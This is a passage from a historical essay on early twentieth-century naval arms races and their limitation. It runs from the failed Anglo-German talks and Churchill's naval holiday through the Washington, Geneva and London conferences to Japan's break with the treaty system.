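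Grey's offer was just as little use to Germany. German leaders feared that Britain would join France and Russia in a war against them, not that it would attack unprovoked. Grey's wording allowed Britain to join such a war if it judged that Germany had provoked it. Germany would have given up its navy bill, the only thing it had to bargain with, and still risked fighting all three countries.

Bethmann Hollweg's draft neutrality agreement would have taken away Britain's freedom to decide whether to fight. In November 1912 Grey and the French ambassador exchanged letters in which their governments promised to consult each other if either feared an attack, but explicitly remained free to make that decision. Skold therefore seems wrong to argue that the neutrality agreement would not have differed much from Britain's existing understandings with France and Russia, which also guaranteed nothing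 on paper.

The German government published the navy bill in late March, and the Reichstag passed it by large majorities. Metternich, who had warned Berlin that building more ships would lead to war, resigned.

### Could Bethmann Hollweg have given way?

Bönker argues that the talks "never stood a chance". Tirpitz could block any deal that touched the fleet, because the Kaiser sided with him, and Britain wanted an agreement only as a cheaper way of keeping a clear lead. Haldane came home with much the same impression of Berlin. He thought the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was sincere but doubted that he could get his way, and had heard talk of Tirpitz replacing him.

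Some evidence points the other way. Bethmann Hollweg offered his resignation twice after the mission, and H. H. Asquith, the British prime minister, later thought Bethmann had made a fatal mistake in not insisting on resigning. Bethmann also had allies. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending. The Social Democrats, who opposed the navy bills, had become the largest party in the Reichstag that January. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that the mood there was no longer so hostile to a pause in building.

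Although the navy had opponents, that did not mean a majority favored dropping the bill. Bethmann Hollweg wrote in 1919 that he could not have abandoned the bill without a visible change in Germany's general political situation, which meant something close to the neutrality promise that Britain had refused. He thought the talks failed less because of ships than because a real understanding with Germany would have left France and Russia unable to count on British support. If he was right, the talks would probably have failed even without Tirpitz.

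### Churchill's ratio and the naval holiday

Churchill presented his first naval budget to the Commons on 18 March 1912. The Spectator (1912) reported that Britain would abandon the two-power standard and instead keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany had planned under its existing law, or 16 for every 10. It would build two ships for every one that Germany added beyond that plan. Churchill hoped announcing this in advance would convince the Germans that extra ships would leave them further behind.

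He then proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany built none of the three capital ships it was planning for 1913, Britain would drop the five it would otherwise build in reply. This would need no treaty or negotiation, since each side could see whether the other had started any ships. He repeated the offer in March 1913, and again that October in Manchester, when he proposed that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. He reckoned this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

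Maurer (2014) reports that the Kaiser sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies, that Tirpitz feared a holiday would encourage his opponents in the Reichstag, and that there was concern about unemployment in the shipyards. Skold adds that the proposal would have covered only yards in Britain itself, leaving the rest of the Empire free to build. Above all, a holiday would have frozen the race while Britain was well ahead, and the German government wanted a political agreement before it would discuss ships.

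The idea was hardly more popular in London. Foreign Office officials distrusted any naval negotiation with Germany, and George V agreed with the Kaiser that Churchill should drop the subject. Bönker dismisses the holiday as propaganda. Churchill certainly had a domestic motive, since many Liberals resented paying for battleships and he needed to show them that Germany was to blame. But he also kept working on the idea in private. In May 1914 he hoped to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta, and drew up an agenda that included a holiday, a limit on the size of capital ships, fewer warships in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce spying. Grey and Asquith stopped him from going. The Washington treaty of 1922 included a ten-year naval holiday.

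Tirpitz was less hostile to the ratio than to the holiday. In February 1913 he told the Reichstag's budget committee that 16 to 10 was acceptable. The concession was smaller than it seemed. Against 45 British ships, his original 2:3 ratio would have meant 30 German ones and Churchill's meant 28, while Germany had 26. Churchill also did not see the ratio as permanent, because he had justified it partly by Britain's large lead in older battleships, which would count for less each year. Grey privately attributed Tirpitz's remark to the cost of the army bill that the German government was about to introduce.

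### Why the race slackened

Grey was probably right. Germany's army laws of 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 men in total, and the second was so expensive that it required a special levy on wealth. Echevarria sees them as a response to Germany's diplomatic defeats at least as much as to Russia's military recovery. Whatever the reason, Germany had decided that its security depended on its army, and the navy received what money was left. Echevarria considers the naval race over by the middle of 1913.

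The 1908 law had already scheduled some of the fall in shipbuilding, providing for four capital ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Tirpitz hoped the 1912 law would raise the rate to three, but had to settle for two and three in alternate years. Skold attributes the slower pace to the government's failure to find the money, but that explains only why Tirpitz could not reverse the scheduled fall.

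In the spring of 1914 the Kaiser still wanted more ships, but Tirpitz told him they could not have them because the Reichstag would not pay and a new programme would only help Churchill get more money for his own. Tirpitz asked instead for an extra 150 to 200 million marks, largely to make the existing fleet readier for war, and Bethmann Hollweg fended off the request.

The slower naval race did not save Britain money. In *Mr Churchill's Statement* (Hansard, 1913), Churchill explained why the naval budget was well above that of 1911–12 even though less work was going into capital ships. One reason was that Britain was keeping more ships fully manned in response to the German law of 1912. The budget for 1914–15 was the largest that Parliament had ever voted for the navy. The two countries were now competing less over the number of battleships and more over how many were ready to fight.

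Relations did improve. Haldane and Bethmann Hollweg had also discussed Africa and the Baghdad railway, a German-backed line through the Ottoman Empire towards the Persian Gulf, and these talks continued after the naval talks failed. By the summer of 1914 the two governments had drafted agreements on the railway and on the future of Portugal's African colonies if Portugal chose to give them up. They also worked together to stop the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. But the naval race was not about these issues. Grey had said that he could accommodate German colonies in Africa, but that the fleet was a matter of survival. Agreements on railways and colonies therefore could not settle the quarrel behind the race, in the way the border award had for Chile and Argentina.

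The two sides had not changed their minds about each other either. In December 1912 the Kaiser wrote to Ballin that he had always looked on Britain as an enemy "in a military sense". In February 1914 Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, called Germany "so unscrupulous an adversary" that even negotiating over ships would be highly dangerous.

The race petered out in these two years, as the Anglo-French ironclad race had done in the 1860s. Germany slowed down because it could not pay for a fleet and a larger army at once. Britain had more ships than Churchill's ratio called for, since 60% above Germany's 26 would have been about 42. There is little sign that either country held back because the other did, as a tacit bargain would require. The two years still resembled informal arms control in that both governments announced their plans and kept fairly close to them. Britain knew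 from Germany's navy laws how many ships to expect years in advance, and Germany knew from Churchill's ratio how Britain would respond.

### War by another route

In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb had killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, and Germany's war plan called for an attack on Russia's ally France by way of Belgium. The crisis had nothing to do with battleships. But Germany had moved money from its navy to its army since 1912, and this had made the race on land worse because France and Russia enlarged their own armies in response.

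The naval race still affected events in the summer of 1914. Bönker thinks that losing it added to German leaders' panic that their country was missing its chance to be a world power, and made them readier to gamble in July. The race also tied Britain more closely to France. In 1912 Churchill brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face the German fleet, while France moved most of its own battleships to the Mediterranean and left its northern coast exposed. On 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to protect that coast from the German navy.

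Germany invaded Belgium two days later, and Britain declared war. Haldane had warned Bethmann Hollweg in February 1912 that Germany could not rely on British neutrality if it attacked France, and that Britain had treaty obligations to Belgium. A deal on battleships would have left both commitments in place.

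## The Washington Conference of 1921–22

Germany lost its fleet at the end of the First World War, and by 1920 Britain was close to another naval race, this time with the United States and Japan, which had fought on its side. In Washington on 6 February 1922, the three countries, together with France and Italy, signed a treaty that ended this race. They agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and to begin almost no new ones for ten years. Before the war, Churchill had proposed a one-year pause in battleship building to Germany, without success.

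### Three building programmes

In 1916 the US Congress authorised 156 warships, including 16 capital ships, to give the country a navy as strong as any in the world. American yards then spent the war building destroyers to fight submarines, so in the autumn of 1921 fifteen of the sixteen capital ships were still unfinished. The historian Thomas Buckley writes in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, that the least advanced was about 4% complete and the most advanced 86%. Together they would have made the American battle fleet the most powerful in the world.

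Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its navy had named the United States as its hypothetical enemy in 1907, at first mainly to justify its budget. Sadao Asada, writing in the same volume, finds that by 1918 a growing number of officers saw the United States as a real enemy. Japan had used the First World War to expand in China and Siberia, and the United States was trying to contain that expansion.

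At the end of the war Britain cancelled three large battlecruisers, hoping that the United States would slow down too, but American building continued. In 1919 David Lloyd George, by then prime minister, threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations unless President Woodrow Wilson accepted a naval limit. Later that year he sent Sir Edward Grey to Washington as ambassador to seek one. Neither attempt worked, and in the winter of 1920–21 the cabinet reluctantly decided to compete. Lloyd George expected "precisely the same tension" as Britain once had with Germany. By November 1921 Britain had ordered four battlecruisers that would be larger than any warship afloat.

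The United States and Japan were building warships mainly to counter each other. But Lloyd George feared that one of the two fleets might eventually be used against Britain, so Britain had to respond to both, much as Chile had responded to battleships that Argentina bought to counter Brazil.

Buckley estimates that if the United States, Britain and Japan had finished their building programmes, their fleets in 1928 would have stood at 10:11:9 in tonnage. The United States would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars for a fleet slightly smaller than Britain's and slightly larger than Japan's.

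### Money and public pressure

Japan was under the most financial strain. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) says that naval construction took as much as a third of Japan's national budget, though that is probably nearer the share for the whole navy. The navy took roughly 13% of US federal spending and 7 or 8% of British central government spending. Japan was also in a recession. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had designed the eight-eight fleet, told a parliamentary committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States.

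Britain owed large war debts to American lenders, and Lloyd George wanted to cut spending to help the economy recover. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the battle of Jutland in 1916, advised the government to keep a second fleet of 16 capital ships in the Pacific to face Japan. Running that fleet would have cost £14 million a year, not including the cost of ships or bases.

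The United States could afford its ships, but many voters did not want to pay for them. In December 1920 Senator William Borah proposed that the three countries cut their naval building by half. Peace groups, churches and much of the press took up the idea. So did women's organisations, which politicians had more reason to listen to now that women across the country had the vote. In May 1921 the Senate backed a call for talks with no votes against. Buckley thinks that most of the public cared much more about lower taxes than about preventing war. The wish for lower taxes was enough to put the ships in doubt, because Congress had to approve the money each year.

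President Warren Harding, who took office in March 1921, had campaigned for a big navy. He also needed a foreign policy of his own, since his party had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations. In July his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other powers to Washington to discuss armaments and disputes in the Pacific and East Asia.

### Hughes's opening offer

The conference opened on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected speeches of welcome. Harding gave one, but Hughes then presented a list of battleships to destroy (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

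Hughes began by recalling that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had both passed resolutions asking governments to study limits on armaments, but the arms race had continued. He argued that each naval programme led to another, so governments could not regulate the race and had to end it. He proposed that nobody build capital ships for at least ten years.

He then set out four principles. The three navies would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, and scrap some of their older ones. The strength of the existing fleets, including the work already done on unfinished ships, would determine how much each navy could keep. Capital ship tonnage would be the measure of a navy's strength, and smaller warships would be limited in proportion to it.

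Hughes next proposed that the United States scrap all fifteen of its unfinished ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older battleships. He laid out these American cuts before turning to Britain and Japan.

| Navy | New ships to scrap or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage given up | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 18 |
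| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not started. Once the navies began replacing old ships, the United States and Britain could each have 500,000 tons and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The Tampa Times put the total to be destroyed at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes Britain's four new battlecruisers, but the ship count does not.

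### Why the offer changed the bargaining

Hughes started with the ships. The Spectator (1921) wrote that diplomats in the past would have discussed all the political questions first and then tried to fit their armaments to the answers, probably without result. Hughes also presented his plan in public, so any government that refused would have had to explain to its taxpayers why it wanted to keep paying for warships. Three days later Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister who led the British delegation, accepted the plan "in spirit and in principle", while reminding the conference that the British Empire depended on the sea for its communications.

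Because the offer was specific, the delegates argued about particular ships rather than about what each country needed. According to Markle, Hughes had avoided discussing needs because he expected every navy to find that it needed more. A country that wanted a change had to name the ship it wanted to keep, and the other two could ask for something in return.

The United States also offered to give up the most, 45% of all the tonnage in the plan. Hughes's plan was much harder to dismiss as a trick because it would stop the race before the United States could take the lead, whereas Churchill's holiday would have frozen the Anglo-German race while Britain was well ahead.

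As a costly signal, though, the offer was weaker than it looked, since Congress might never have paid to finish the ships. Buckley describes Hughes as turning a programme that neither Congress nor the public wanted into a diplomatic asset. Yet the British and Japanese could not count on Congress refusing. Three of the American battleships could have been ready within another 18 months, and if Britain and Japan had rejected the offer, Harding might have been able to get the money.

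Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly at first, but if the other powers refused, he would curse them and throw the United States into the race. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, a member of the American delegation, wrote in his diary that he did not for a moment expect Britain or Japan to accept. If they refused, they would take the blame and Congress would be more likely to vote for the ships.

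### The ratio and the Pacific bases

Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, was astonished by Hughes's speech but decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan in general. He still asked for a ratio of 10:7 with the United States instead of 10:6. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation, considered 10:7 the least Japan could safely accept.

The difference between 10:7 and 10:6 mattered because both navies used the same rule. Japanese planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, which was too little. At 10:6 it would be 67% stronger. American planners also thought they needed a superiority of three to two, as the Japanese knew from a confidential American war plan they had obtained in 1920. Both navies had learned their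 strategy from the American writer Alfred Thayer Mahan. Because they shared this rule, a ratio that made one navy safe would leave the other feeling weak.

The negotiators resolved the dispute over the ratio by limiting bases as well as ships. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific would need docks, fuel and repairs, and the United States had no strong base in the Philippines or Guam. If it promised not to build one, its advantage in battleships would count for much less near Japan. On 1 December Kato Tomosaburo told Balfour that an agreement on bases would make the lower ratio easier to accept, and Balfour passed this on to Hughes. The Japanese government dropped its demand for 10:7 later that month.

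Hughes gave up little, because Senators Lodge and Oscar Underwood, the two party leaders in the Senate, had already told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for the bases. *The Purposes of Arms Control* presents the treaty as both an attempt to make defence easier in the Pacific and a way for Britain and the United States to gain an advantage over Japan. These aims were compatible because Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for greater safety in its own waters.

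The agreement nearly failed over the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but Japan had hurried to complete it and insisted that it belonged in the existing fleet. It was one of the most powerful battleships in the world, with 16-inch guns and a higher speed than any American battleship. If Japan kept it, the fleets would no longer match the ratio.

The three delegations settled this on 15 December by allowing more ships. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and agreed to scrap the older *Settsu*. The United States would finish two of its new battleships and scrap two older ones, and Britain would build two new ships of 35,000 tons and scrap four. This preserved the ratio, but building would now stop only after a few more ships were finished. The agreement also helped the British Admiralty, which had opposed the holiday because it wanted ships that used the lessons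 of the war and feared that idle yards would lose the ability to build them.

The delegations also quarrelled over which islands the ban on bases covered. They had exempted "the islands composing Japan proper", and Japan claimed that this included Amami-Oshima and the Bonin Islands, well to the south of its main islands. Britain and the United States disagreed. Kato Tomosaburo warned his government in January that if the ban on bases collapsed, the ratio would too, and he recommended giving way. The final treaty listed both places among those that Japan could not fortify further.

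### What the decoded cables were worth

The Americans read Japan's diplomatic cables throughout the conference. Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking office in New York for the State and War Departments, and its staff, then fourteen people, produced several thousand translations in three months.

The most valuable was a cable that Tokyo sent on 28 November and Yardley's office translated on 2 December. It told the delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States, and gave them a series of positions to fall back on:

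1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, with the *Mutsu* in place of the *Settsu* and a limit on Pacific fortifications.
4. Hughes's original plan, which they should avoid if possible.

The final agreement closely matched the third position. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a US National Security Agency history, concludes that Hughes only had to keep pressing. Yardley compared it to playing stud poker after seeing the other player's hidden card.

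Markle is less impressed, because Hughes held much the same position throughout and had other sources. By 23 November the American ambassador in Tokyo had reported that the Japanese government strongly wanted an agreement and was unlikely to support Kato if he took an extreme position. The dates support Markle, since Hughes told the ambassador on 27 November that he would stand by his original ratio, five days before he could have read the famous cable.

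The tonnage in dispute was also small. Under the final limits, a ratio of 10:6.5 would have given Japan about 26,000 more tons than 10:6, less than one battleship of the largest size allowed. Even 10:7 would have added only one and a half such ships. The Japanese navy thought this difference could decide a war, so it was not trivial, but all three countries would have lost far more if the conference had failed.

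The cables probably helped most by reassuring Hughes that he could wait without wrecking the talks. Cables from the summer had already suggested that Britain and Japan were not working together against him. Others showed how much Japan cared about American bases in the Pacific, an issue on which Hughes could easily make concessions. Nedved (2023) adds that the office learned how far Japan would go to settle a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea telegraph cables met.

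### The Five-Power Treaty

France and Italy joined the three main powers in the naval treaty. France wanted as many capital ships as Japan and more than Italy, but it was still paying to rebuild after the war and had no large building programme to bargain with. It accepted equality with Italy only on condition that the treaty set no limit on the total for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This suited the British, who wanted more cruisers and could let France take the blame for the missing limit.

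The treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series Foreign Relations of the United States, had these main terms:

- **Capital ships:** The United States and Britain could replace their fleets up to 525,000 tons each, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each.
- **Size and guns:** No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.
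- **Holiday:** No country could begin a capital ship for ten years, with exceptions for Britain's two new battleships and for some French and Italian replacements. After that, a new ship could replace an old one only when the old one was 20 years old.
- **Aircraft carriers:** The United States and Britain could have 135,000 tons each, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each.
- **Scrapping:** Each navy had six months to make the condemned ships useless for war, by removing their guns, turrets and other equipment, and 18 months to finish the job. It could sink a ship, break it up, or in a few cases turn it into a target or an aircraft carrier.
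- **Bases:** The United States, Britain and Japan could not add to their fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa. Hawaii, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and the main Japanese islands were exempt.

Many accounts give the five shares as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The French and Italian figures of 1.75 fit Hughes's original limit of 500,000 tons for the two largest navies. Under the final limit of 525,000 tons, they were closer to 1.67.

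The treaty took effect when the governments exchanged ratifications on 17 August 1923, as the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) records. It was to remain in force until at least the end of 1936. The amount of money it saved is less clear. Buckley puts American naval spending at around $350 million a year throughout the 1920s, and thinks some of the money for battleships went to aircraft carriers and naval aviation instead. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

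### The alliance and China

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. The United States believed that Japan was using the alliance to expand in Asia with British support, though it did not expect Britain to join Japan in a war against the United States. Canada wanted the alliance to end too, because a quarrel between the United States and Japan could expose it to American retaliation. Britain did not want to offend Japan by simply dropping the alliance.

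The Four-Power Treaty formally replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with an agreement that committed nobody to fight. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect each other's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult if a dispute arose. Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922), from a Hong Kong yearbook, printed the text under the heading "The Quadruple Alliance". Some American senators feared that the treaty was indeed an alliance, and Harding had to accept a reservation denying it. Lodge had the Senate vote on the Four-Power Treaty before the naval treaty, and told his colleagues that they had to approve the first before they could have the naval limits. The Four-Power Treaty passed with only a few votes to spare, while only one senator voted against the naval treaty.

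The five naval powers signed the Nine-Power Treaty with China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, and all agreed to respect China's independence and allow equal trade there. This had been American policy for two decades, but Japan had never accepted it in a general treaty. In separate talks, Japan also agreed to return political control of the Chinese province of Shantung, where it had taken over Germany's position during the war, and to withdraw its troops from Siberia.

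These agreements eased the disputes that had made the fleets seem necessary, but they settled less than the border award between Chile and Argentina, which fixed a boundary. The Nine-Power Treaty had no means of enforcement, so it relied on Japan continuing to value good relations with Britain and the United States more than a larger role in China.

### A treaty without inspectors

The naval treaty did not provide for inspectors or any other means of verification. Buckley counts this as a weakness, though he places most of the serious violations in the 1930s. In 1922 few people worried about it, because a capital ship was almost impossible to hide. It was about 200 metres long and usually took three years or more to build. Only a small number of yards had slipways large enough, and only a few firms could make its guns and armour. If a country had tried to build beyond the treaty's limits,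 its rivals could have seen the hull in a busy port long before the ship was usable and started building in reply.

Hughes had also tried to close the gap in information that caused the British scare of 1909, when the Admiralty could see German hulls but not orders for guns and armour. He proposed that no government make parts for a new capital ship before formally authorising it. Each would also tell the others when it authorised a replacement, laid the keel, finished the ship and scrapped the old one. The final treaty kept most of these notification requirements. A false report would have been risky, because naval attachés and journalists could compare it with what they saw in the yards.

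Counting ships was much easier than judging how good they were. According to Markle, the United States learned the true speed of the modernised *Nagato*, the *Mutsu*'s sister ship, only by breaking a Japanese naval code in the 1930s. Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft, because a navy could easily adapt commercial ones. The treaty could do without inspectors largely because it limited the weapons that were easiest to see.

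### What made the difference

The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz suggests that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because no legislature would have paid for a battleship race. John Maurer, an editor of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, disagrees, and his evidence is strong. Money was also short in 1919, yet Lloyd George failed twice that year to get a limit. In 1921 the US Navy still expected to finish its 1916 programme, and Britain was resigned to building eight to twelve new capital ships. Maurer thinks a treaty allowing all three navies to grow, but more slowly, was much more likely than the one they signed.

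Cost therefore explains why the three governments wanted a limit, but not why they set it so low. Hughes was the main reason for that. He ignored his own admirals, who had asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's and strong bases in the Pacific. Timing also helped him, because a year later several more of the ships would have been over half finished and much harder to give up.

Public opinion mattered most in the United States, where it made Congress unwilling to pay. In Japan it was less independent of the government, which admitted in a cable that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support the 10:7 ratio but warned that it could not control opinion for much longer.

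Balfour was probably the easiest of the three main negotiators to replace. He handled the talks over the bases well, but Lloyd George's government was ready to accept the holiday even against the Admiralty's advice. Kato Tomosaburo was the hardest to replace. The Japanese prime minister, Hara Kei, had sent him because no civilian could have held the navy to an agreement. Tirpitz had held much the same position in Germany and used it to block every deal.

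Kato Tomosaburo still did not trust the United States, but he thought Japan could not afford the race and would lose it. He told his colleagues that "avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means is the essence of national defence". By the time Kato Kanji sent objections to Tokyo behind his back, Kato Tomosaburo had already used a private channel to win the support of the government and of Admiral Togo, Japan's most revered naval hero. Beliefs within the navy changed much less than Japan's policy. Asada reports that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji shouted in tears that "war with America starts now".

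The political settlement mattered most to the Americans, who were leaving Japan dominant in the western Pacific. That was easier to justify at home if Japan had lost its British ally and promised restraint in China. The ban on bases did more than either political treaty to make the smaller fleet acceptable to Japan.

Japan's restraint depended heavily on Kato Tomosaburo, who already had cancer during the Washington negotiations. He became prime minister in June 1922 and hoped to put the naval staff firmly under the navy minister, and perhaps to allow civilians to hold that post. He died in August 1923, a week after the treaty took effect, before either reform was made.

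## How the naval limits broke down, 1922–1936

The Washington treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships, but it let each navy build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, provided that no cruiser exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit the numbers of these ships too. By the end of 1936 Japan had left the system and every limit on the size of a fleet had lapsed.

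### A limit that became a target

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and protected or hunted merchant ships. Before 1922 a typical one displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and all five powers built up to that limit because a smaller ship might have to fight a rival's full-sized one. According to Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, American admirals were already planning 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, and Charles Evans Hughes followed their advice when he proposed the limit.

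By 1930 Britain had built or begun fifteen cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan twelve. The US Congress authorised eight in 1924 but did not fund them at first, and only two were in service by the spring of 1930. France and Italy eventually built seven each.

The treaty did not limit submarines at all. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan used this freedom most, to make up for having fewer battleships. France ordered 31 boats of one ocean-going class alone. The treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but did not count those under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to be below that threshold. By 1933 Japan had four carriers, about as many as the United States.

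### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the Washington ratios to smaller warships. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June 1927 and ended the talks without an agreement on 4 August.

Britain and the United States wanted different cruisers. The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and planned for a war with Japan, so they wanted large ships with a long range and 8-inch guns. Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade. Admiral Jellicoe told the conference that Britain needed 70 cruisers. The battle fleet would take 25 of them and about 12 more would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or one for every 2,500 miles. (This came close to showing that no affordable number would be enough.)

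The Americans first proposed limiting themselves and Britain to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each. The British figure came to about 600,000 tons. Congress would never have paid for a fleet of that size, so a treaty that allowed it would have given the United States equality only on paper. But a low total made up of large ships would have given Britain too few ships. The British therefore proposed limiting the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns and restricting all later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, the type the Americans least wanted.

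Neither country was seriously preparing to fight the other, and both navies regarded Japan as the more likely enemy. A security dilemma explains little of the quarrel, much of which was about status. Winston Churchill, now Chancellor of the Exchequer, complained that the Americans were demanding equality for prestige rather than need, and he persuaded the cabinet not to concede equality in small cruisers.

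Naval officers had far more influence at the 1927 Geneva conference than at the Washington conference. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones was a full American delegate, and Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, an adviser, wrote that the United States "could quite well afford to break up the conference" rather than give way. In July the British and Japanese worked out a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each, including twelve heavy cruisers, and Japan 325,000 tons, including eight. Schofield rewrote the American delegation's draft cable home to remove its arguments for concessions, and the US government rejected the compromise. The British cabinet also disliked it and had called its delegates back to London.

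Fanning puts more of the blame on the two leaders. Coolidge spent that summer in South Dakota and told his Secretary of State not to deviate from the American plan. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, thought failure would not harm his government. The admirals could dominate because nobody above them wanted a treaty enough to overrule them. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that the governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should go back to giving advice.

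Churchill had predicted that without a treaty the Americans would build slowly as long as Britain did. Britain tried building slowly and, by TIME's account, cut the next year's programme from three cruisers to one. But in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers and a carrier. The Americans were far behind and wanted to catch up, so British restraint gave them no reason to build slowly.

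### London, 1930

The United States and Britain both changed leaders in 1929. Herbert Hoover, a Quaker, became president in March, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in June. They met that October at Hoover's camp in Virginia, and MacDonald brought no military advisers. By then Britain had lowered its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. Hoover's senior admirals insisted on 21 heavy cruisers, but he found one, William Pratt, who thought good ships with 6-inch guns could replace some of them, and the American delegation settled for 18.

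Hoover's negotiators had also suggested a "yardstick", a formula to convert ships of different size, age and armament into a common unit, but nobody could agree on one. MacDonald compared the two sides to the fox and the stork, who each served dinner in a dish the other could not eat from. The treaty did include one exchange rate. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it swapped all three, its cruisers would total 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. Each country could then have the mix of ships it preferred and still tell its voters that the fleets were equal.

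| Limits in the 1930 treaty (tons) | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (8-inch guns) | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15) | 108,400 (12) | 60% |
| Light cruisers (guns up to 6.1 inches) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

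Japan had come to the conference wanting 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, agreed on a compromise that delayed some of the American ships. The United States would not begin its last three heavy cruisers until 1933, 1934 and 1935, too late to finish more than one before the treaty expired. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers had 72% of the tonnage of the first fifteen American ones.

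The Depression contributed less to this agreement than its timing suggests. Britain sent out the invitations on 7 October 1929, about three weeks before the Wall Street crash, and by then Britain and the United States had already narrowed their main differences. The Depression made naval spending harder to defend, but it also made shipyard jobs more important, which made disarmament somewhat less popular. Financial concerns had a more direct effect in Japan, where the government was returning to the gold standard and wanted Western loans.

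All five powers signed the treaty on 22 April 1930. Article 1, as given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in replacing battleships to the end of 1936. But France would not limit its smaller ships without a security guarantee, which neither Britain nor the United States would give, and it refused equality with Italy. The limits in the table therefore bound only the other three powers, and an "escalator clause" let any of them exceed the limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them threatened its security.

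### Japan turns against the treaties

Since 1922 the Japanese navy had been divided between a "treaty faction", which thought Japan was safer with limits than in an open race, and a "fleet faction", which wanted at least 70% or no treaty. Kato Kanji, who had wept over the Washington ratio, was now chief of the Naval General Staff. Kato Tomosaburo, who had overruled him on the ratio, was dead, and the new navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, had far less authority. When the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted the London terms over the staff's objections, Kato Kanji said it was like "offering us the crumbs and telling us to eat them".

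The dispute then became constitutional. Under the Meiji constitution the emperor held supreme command of the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. The naval staff argued that the size of the fleet was part of this command, so the cabinet had no right to settle it alone. Hamaguchi answered that the treaty was a matter of politics and economics. After weeks of argument the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, voted unanimously to ratify. But Kato Kanji resigned in protest, and Takarabe and other officers on both sides of the dispute also left their posts. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following August.

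Hamaguchi's government had bet that cooperation with the West would bring trade and credit. In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs, and during the slump Japan's foreign trade fell by 40%. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, breaking Japan's promise in the Nine-Power Treaty to respect China's independence. When the League of Nations condemned the occupation in 1933, Japan announced that it would leave the League.

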